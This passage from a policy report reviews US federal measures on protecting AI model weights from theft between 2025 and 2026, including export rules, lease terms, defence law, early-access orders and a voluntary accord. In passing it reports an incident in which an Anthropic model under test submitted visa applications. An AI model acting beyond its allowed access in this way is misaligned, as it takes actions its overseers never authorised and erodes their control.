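Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, but there is no public report of whether he issued it. Biden's annex already existed when he signed NSM-25. Trump's order rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably included that annex. Unless the agencies had other secret instructions, they spent at least part of the summer of 2026 without presidential guidance on how to counter foreign adversaries' use of AI, the most sensitive part of the subject.

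## Binding security rules tried by other means

Neither NSM-25 nor NSPM-11 required AI developers to protect their model weights. But the government could also impose requirements on companies directly, through export law, leases of federal land and defence contracts. Between January 2025 and December 2026, two administrations and Congress tried all three on AI. Biden issued the most detailed security rules in his last week in office, but no company ever had to follow them.

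### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule, which is best known for limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The rule also created a separate export control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the models "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, and said the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold for its reporting duty.

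The threshold could also rise. Under the legal text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control did not apply to a model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was exempt. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. This test was also more usable than NSM-25's phrase "near the cutting-edge", since a developer could ask Commerce to confirm that its model fell outside the control.

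A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. Commerce would presume against approval if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those 19 places could do without a licence if they kept the weights out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and if the facility storing them met conditions on three subjects:

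- **The building.** The data centre had to meet requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the government's security level for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- **The weights.** The operator had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used. It had to work out how fast each connection that could reach the weights needed to send data, and then cap the connection at that speed.
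- **The staff.** Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could have unescorted access. People who had worked for companies based there needed extra vetting, and the operator had to run a programme against insider threats.

The speed cap was probably the best of these ideas. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and an administrator's connection is capped at the 10 kilobytes a second it needs. A spy using that connection would need more than three years to copy the model. Without a cap, a spy could copy it over an ordinary office line in days. The rule also limited any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months, about 63 kilobytes a second for one terabyte, to a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering customers' questions. A chatbot sending text to a thousand customers at once would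 exceed that speed, so nearly every commercial service would have had to meet this condition.

The rule dealt with both misuse and theft. The licence controlled who received the weights, and Commerce justified it on regional stability grounds. The storage conditions were plainly meant to prevent theft. They also addressed foreign data laws that make a company keep a copy of its model abroad, a problem NSM-25 had identified without giving anyone a tool to solve it. An American developer could have kept its weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil without a licence. If Brazil had insisted on a Brazilian-owned operator, the developer would have needed a licence that Commerce expected to refuse.

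The rule had two large gaps. It exempted intentional publication, so a developer could lawfully post its weights publicly but could not store the same file in a poorly guarded building in São Paulo. That was fair to open-source developers but odd if the aim was to preserve a national lead. More importantly, export controls have little effect on weights that stay in the United States. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but the rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the 19 places. A developer that kept every copy in Virginia therefore had no new security duty under this control, even though a Virginia data centre is a likely target for spies.

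Commerce abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Commerce said the rule hurt American industry and innovation. No one had to meet the main deadline for the storage conditions, 15 January 2026.

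The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect on 12 May 2026, and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to replace it. For a year and a half, the United States had a detailed regulation on guarding model weights that companies could ignore without facing enforcement. GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the regulation was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

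Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, Gayed reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new regulation took effect on 19 November and requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore, but exempts American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said the new regulation was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The announcement covers chips and servers and does not mention model weights.

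### Security terms for building on federal land

The day after the diffusion rule, Biden took a different approach with Executive Order 14141, which directed agencies to find federal sites suitable for AI data centres and clean power and lease them to developers, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Developers had trouble finding land with enough electricity, so the government could ask for something in return for the sites.

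Under the order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), a developer that won a site had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and protect property including model weights on the site. It also had to work with the AI Safety Institute on assessing its models for national security risks. The order therefore covered theft and misuse together, which section 3.2 of NSM-25 did not. The order's grounds were economic competitiveness and national security.

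A lease avoids the legal problem that stopped Biden from ordering companies to secure their models. The company agrees to the terms in exchange for the use of federal land, and the government can enforce them like any other contract. Unlike the diffusion rule, these terms applied inside the United States, where American developers keep most of their weights. But they bound only companies that chose federal land. A developer could avoid them by renting from a private landlord, and one that accepted them would have had to protect only the copies of its weights on the federal site.

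CounselStack records that Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which also dealt with data centres. No developer appears to have signed a lease on Biden's terms in the six months they were in force.

### What Congress enacted

Congress has done more than either president to create a lasting security duty, though it targeted suppliers to the Pentagon. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, was enacted on 18 December 2025 and included that year's intelligence authorisation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions and noted that many are about adopting AI faster.

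Section 1513 orders the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, and to weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the framework's subjects include staff risks, suppliers, tampering, incident reporting and the theft of systems and data. A framework that covers the theft of AI systems would almost certainly have to cover model weights. ARI expects the procurement rules to give companies a commercial reason to protect themselves against model theft.

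The law applies to private companies through their contracts with the Pentagon. The Pentagon first writes the framework, then adds it to its procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires suppliers to show that their security is good enough. Officials then put the requirements in contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) told the firm's clients that the requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A contractor that failed to meet them could lose the work, and one that lied about its security could face a fraud suit.

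Section 1513 could become a real duty to protect weights for the developers that matter most. But the duty depends on the framework, and contractors owe nothing new until the Pentagon puts the framework into their contracts. ARI notes that the framework must consider the risk of slowing progress, which could also weaken the duty. The section is a poor way to protect a national lead because, like other procurement rules, it binds only companies that sell to the government. Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier AI models, had much less reason to care about what the Pentagon requires of its suppliers after it fell out with the Defense Secretary and the government broke with it in February 2026.

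Section 6601 deals more directly with the original concern about spies. It requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Developers don't have to follow the guidance. Biden's staff promised this kind of help in 2024, but it now rests on a statute, which a later president cannot simply rescind.

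Section 1512 puts the burden on the government. It concerns the Pentagon's own AI security policy, and the department had to report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

Later bills have not gone further. The Senate's proposed intelligence-sharing pilot could not set standards for developers, and the House bill on model theft is about foreigners who copy American models. *The Great American AI Act*, a 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, deals with models that pose "catastrophic risks", a term used for accidents and misuse. Neither the Senate nor the House bill had become law by early December 2026, and the discussion draft had not been introduced.

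### Early access for the government

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) attributes the AI industry's success partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order nevertheless set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release.

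Companies had already weakened the plan. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that he postponed the White House ceremony less than two weeks before signing the shorter version.

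The White House justified the order mostly on grounds of cyber defence. It presented the order as a way to strengthen American cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure, and it told agencies to give priority to defending military and civilian government networks. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, officials want to know before criminals can use it. Early access helps with that kind of misuse, but it does nothing to stop a spy from copying the model a month before its release, which would be a worse problem.

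Early access might even help a thief a little, because it gives more people a way to reach unreleased models, which IAPS had warned are the ones most worth stealing. The danger is small if officials test the model on the developer's own servers, and larger if the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies, because the administration kept the framework confidential. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

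### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. This is the only time so far that the federal government has made an American developer withdraw a frontier AI model.

Export law can restrict access to a model even inside the United States, because access by a foreigner can count as an export wherever the foreigner is. Commerce can also require a licence from a single company without writing a general rule. A developer that suddenly needed a licence for every foreign user would have to identify them immediately among millions of accounts. Until it could, the safe course would be to switch the model off for everybody. A power over exports could therefore remove a product from the American market, though Commerce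 might have reached the same result in another way.

The diffusion rule, by contrast, had expressly allowed approved data centres to offer customers access to models through an interface. On 12 June 2026 the rule, including its conditions on storing weights, had not been rescinded, but Commerce was refusing to enforce it. Commerce then used export powers to stop customers from using two models altogether.

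The withdrawal did not make the models harder to steal. Closing a service to customers stops distillation through that service and misuse by those customers, but Commerce's action did not change the developer's own security. The weights presumably stayed on Anthropic's servers for those 19 days and were as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as before.

Its effect went beyond Anthropic. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The analysis concluded that the government now had a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

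### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of all kinds). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Both rent out data centres where other companies run their models, so their signatures would be two of the most important for a policy on stolen weights.

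The accord is about safety. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits, board oversight, and protections against "unintended system access", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). That last phrase could include access by a thief, but it more probably refers to models getting into systems they are not supposed to enter. The government's next step supports this reading. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the first action of Trump's new AI task force, in October, followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

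Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord at first had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

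The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will write its own standards and, somewhat oddly, will hire its auditor a month before it has to have them. Under the diffusion rule, by contrast, an accredited assessor would have checked a data centre every year against a published federal standard and made the result available to Commerce.

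None of the dated commitments mentions theft or model weights. A company could still cover access to its weights in its technical safety controls, and would have good reason to, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's other controls. An auditor might recommend the same. But a company that left weights out would still meet its commitments.

### Whether pressure can do the work of a rule

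No federal measure since 2024 has put into practice a general requirement that AI developers protect their model weights. The diffusion rule would have created one for copies held abroad, but nobody enforced it. Section 1513 may create one for companies that sell to the Pentagon.

California has gone further than the federal government in one respect. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by following a weak plan.

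Federal officials now rely mainly on voluntary terms. The case for this approach is that it works quickly. Commerce took 22 months to issue, abandon and repeal the diffusion rule, and no developer changed its security because of it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two models at Commerce's demand, and OpenAI then held back part of a release because officials asked. Companies that saw this will probably meet the accord's December deadlines unless they have a very good excuse. The terms are voluntary only in name, because ignoring Commerce is also dangerous. Violations of export law can bring civil and criminal penalties, and the statute shields most export decisions from ordinary court review.

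A serious weakness of pressure, though, is that it can enforce only what officials have asked for. They have asked for early access, limited releases, reports of rogue behaviour, auditors and safety teams. There is no public sign that they have asked any developer to keep its weights on dedicated machines or to cap the speed of an administrator's connection. A company could do everything officials have asked and still leave its weights easy to steal.

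Terms settled in private also lack some features of a real obligation. A published rule is the same for every company, and a careless developer cannot claim that it did not know about it. Private terms can differ between companies and change with the officials in charge, or with a president's opinion of a chief executive. Companies that nobody in Washington is watching feel no pressure, and the company with a good model and the weakest security may well be one that never signed the accord.

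Pressure could also make companies less honest about break-ins. A developer that suspects a theft already has reasons to delay calling the FBI. It may now also worry that Commerce will respond by taking the model off the market, as it did in June, costing the company weeks of revenue. A rule promising lighter treatment to companies that report quickly could reduce this problem, but companies could not rely on such a promise under an unwritten policy.

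A separate security rule, revised often, would answer the best argument against binding rules, which is that they go out of date and that Commerce's first attempt got caught up in a dispute over chip exports. The diffusion rule's conditions on buildings, weights and staff already cover much of what it would need. Commerce could attach similar conditions to any export licence it grants a leading developer, and nearly all leading developers have customers abroad. Using an export licence to regulate a server room in Virginia would stretch the law, so a statute would be a much safer basis. The conditions might not keep out the best foreign intelligence services, but they would make a theft slower and easier to notice.

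The table compares the federal measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it bound | Security measure | Theft or misuse | Enforcement | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Companies sending advanced closed weights abroad | Licences; secure buildings, dedicated devices, speed caps, staff vetting | Both; storage conditions aimed at theft | Export penalties, loss of licences | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
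| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Developers leasing federal sites | Cyber, supply-chain and physical standards, including for weights | Both | Lease terms | Revoked July 2025 |
| Defence act, section 1513, December 2025 | The Pentagon, then its AI suppliers | Security framework covering theft, tampering and staff | Mainly theft and tampering | Procurement rules and certification | Law; suppliers' duties depend on the framework |
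| Defence act, section 6601, December 2025 | The NSA | Guidance for protecting advanced AI | Theft and sabotage by states | None against developers | Law; guidance is optional for companies |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Agencies; willing developers | Government access up to 30 days before release | Misuse, chiefly cyberattacks | None formally | In force; framework confidential |
| Export action, June 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrawal of two models | Limited access; did not secure weights | Export law | Ended 1 July 2026 |
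| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories, voluntarily | Safety teams, auditors, internal standards | Safety and misuse | None formally; fear of export action | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
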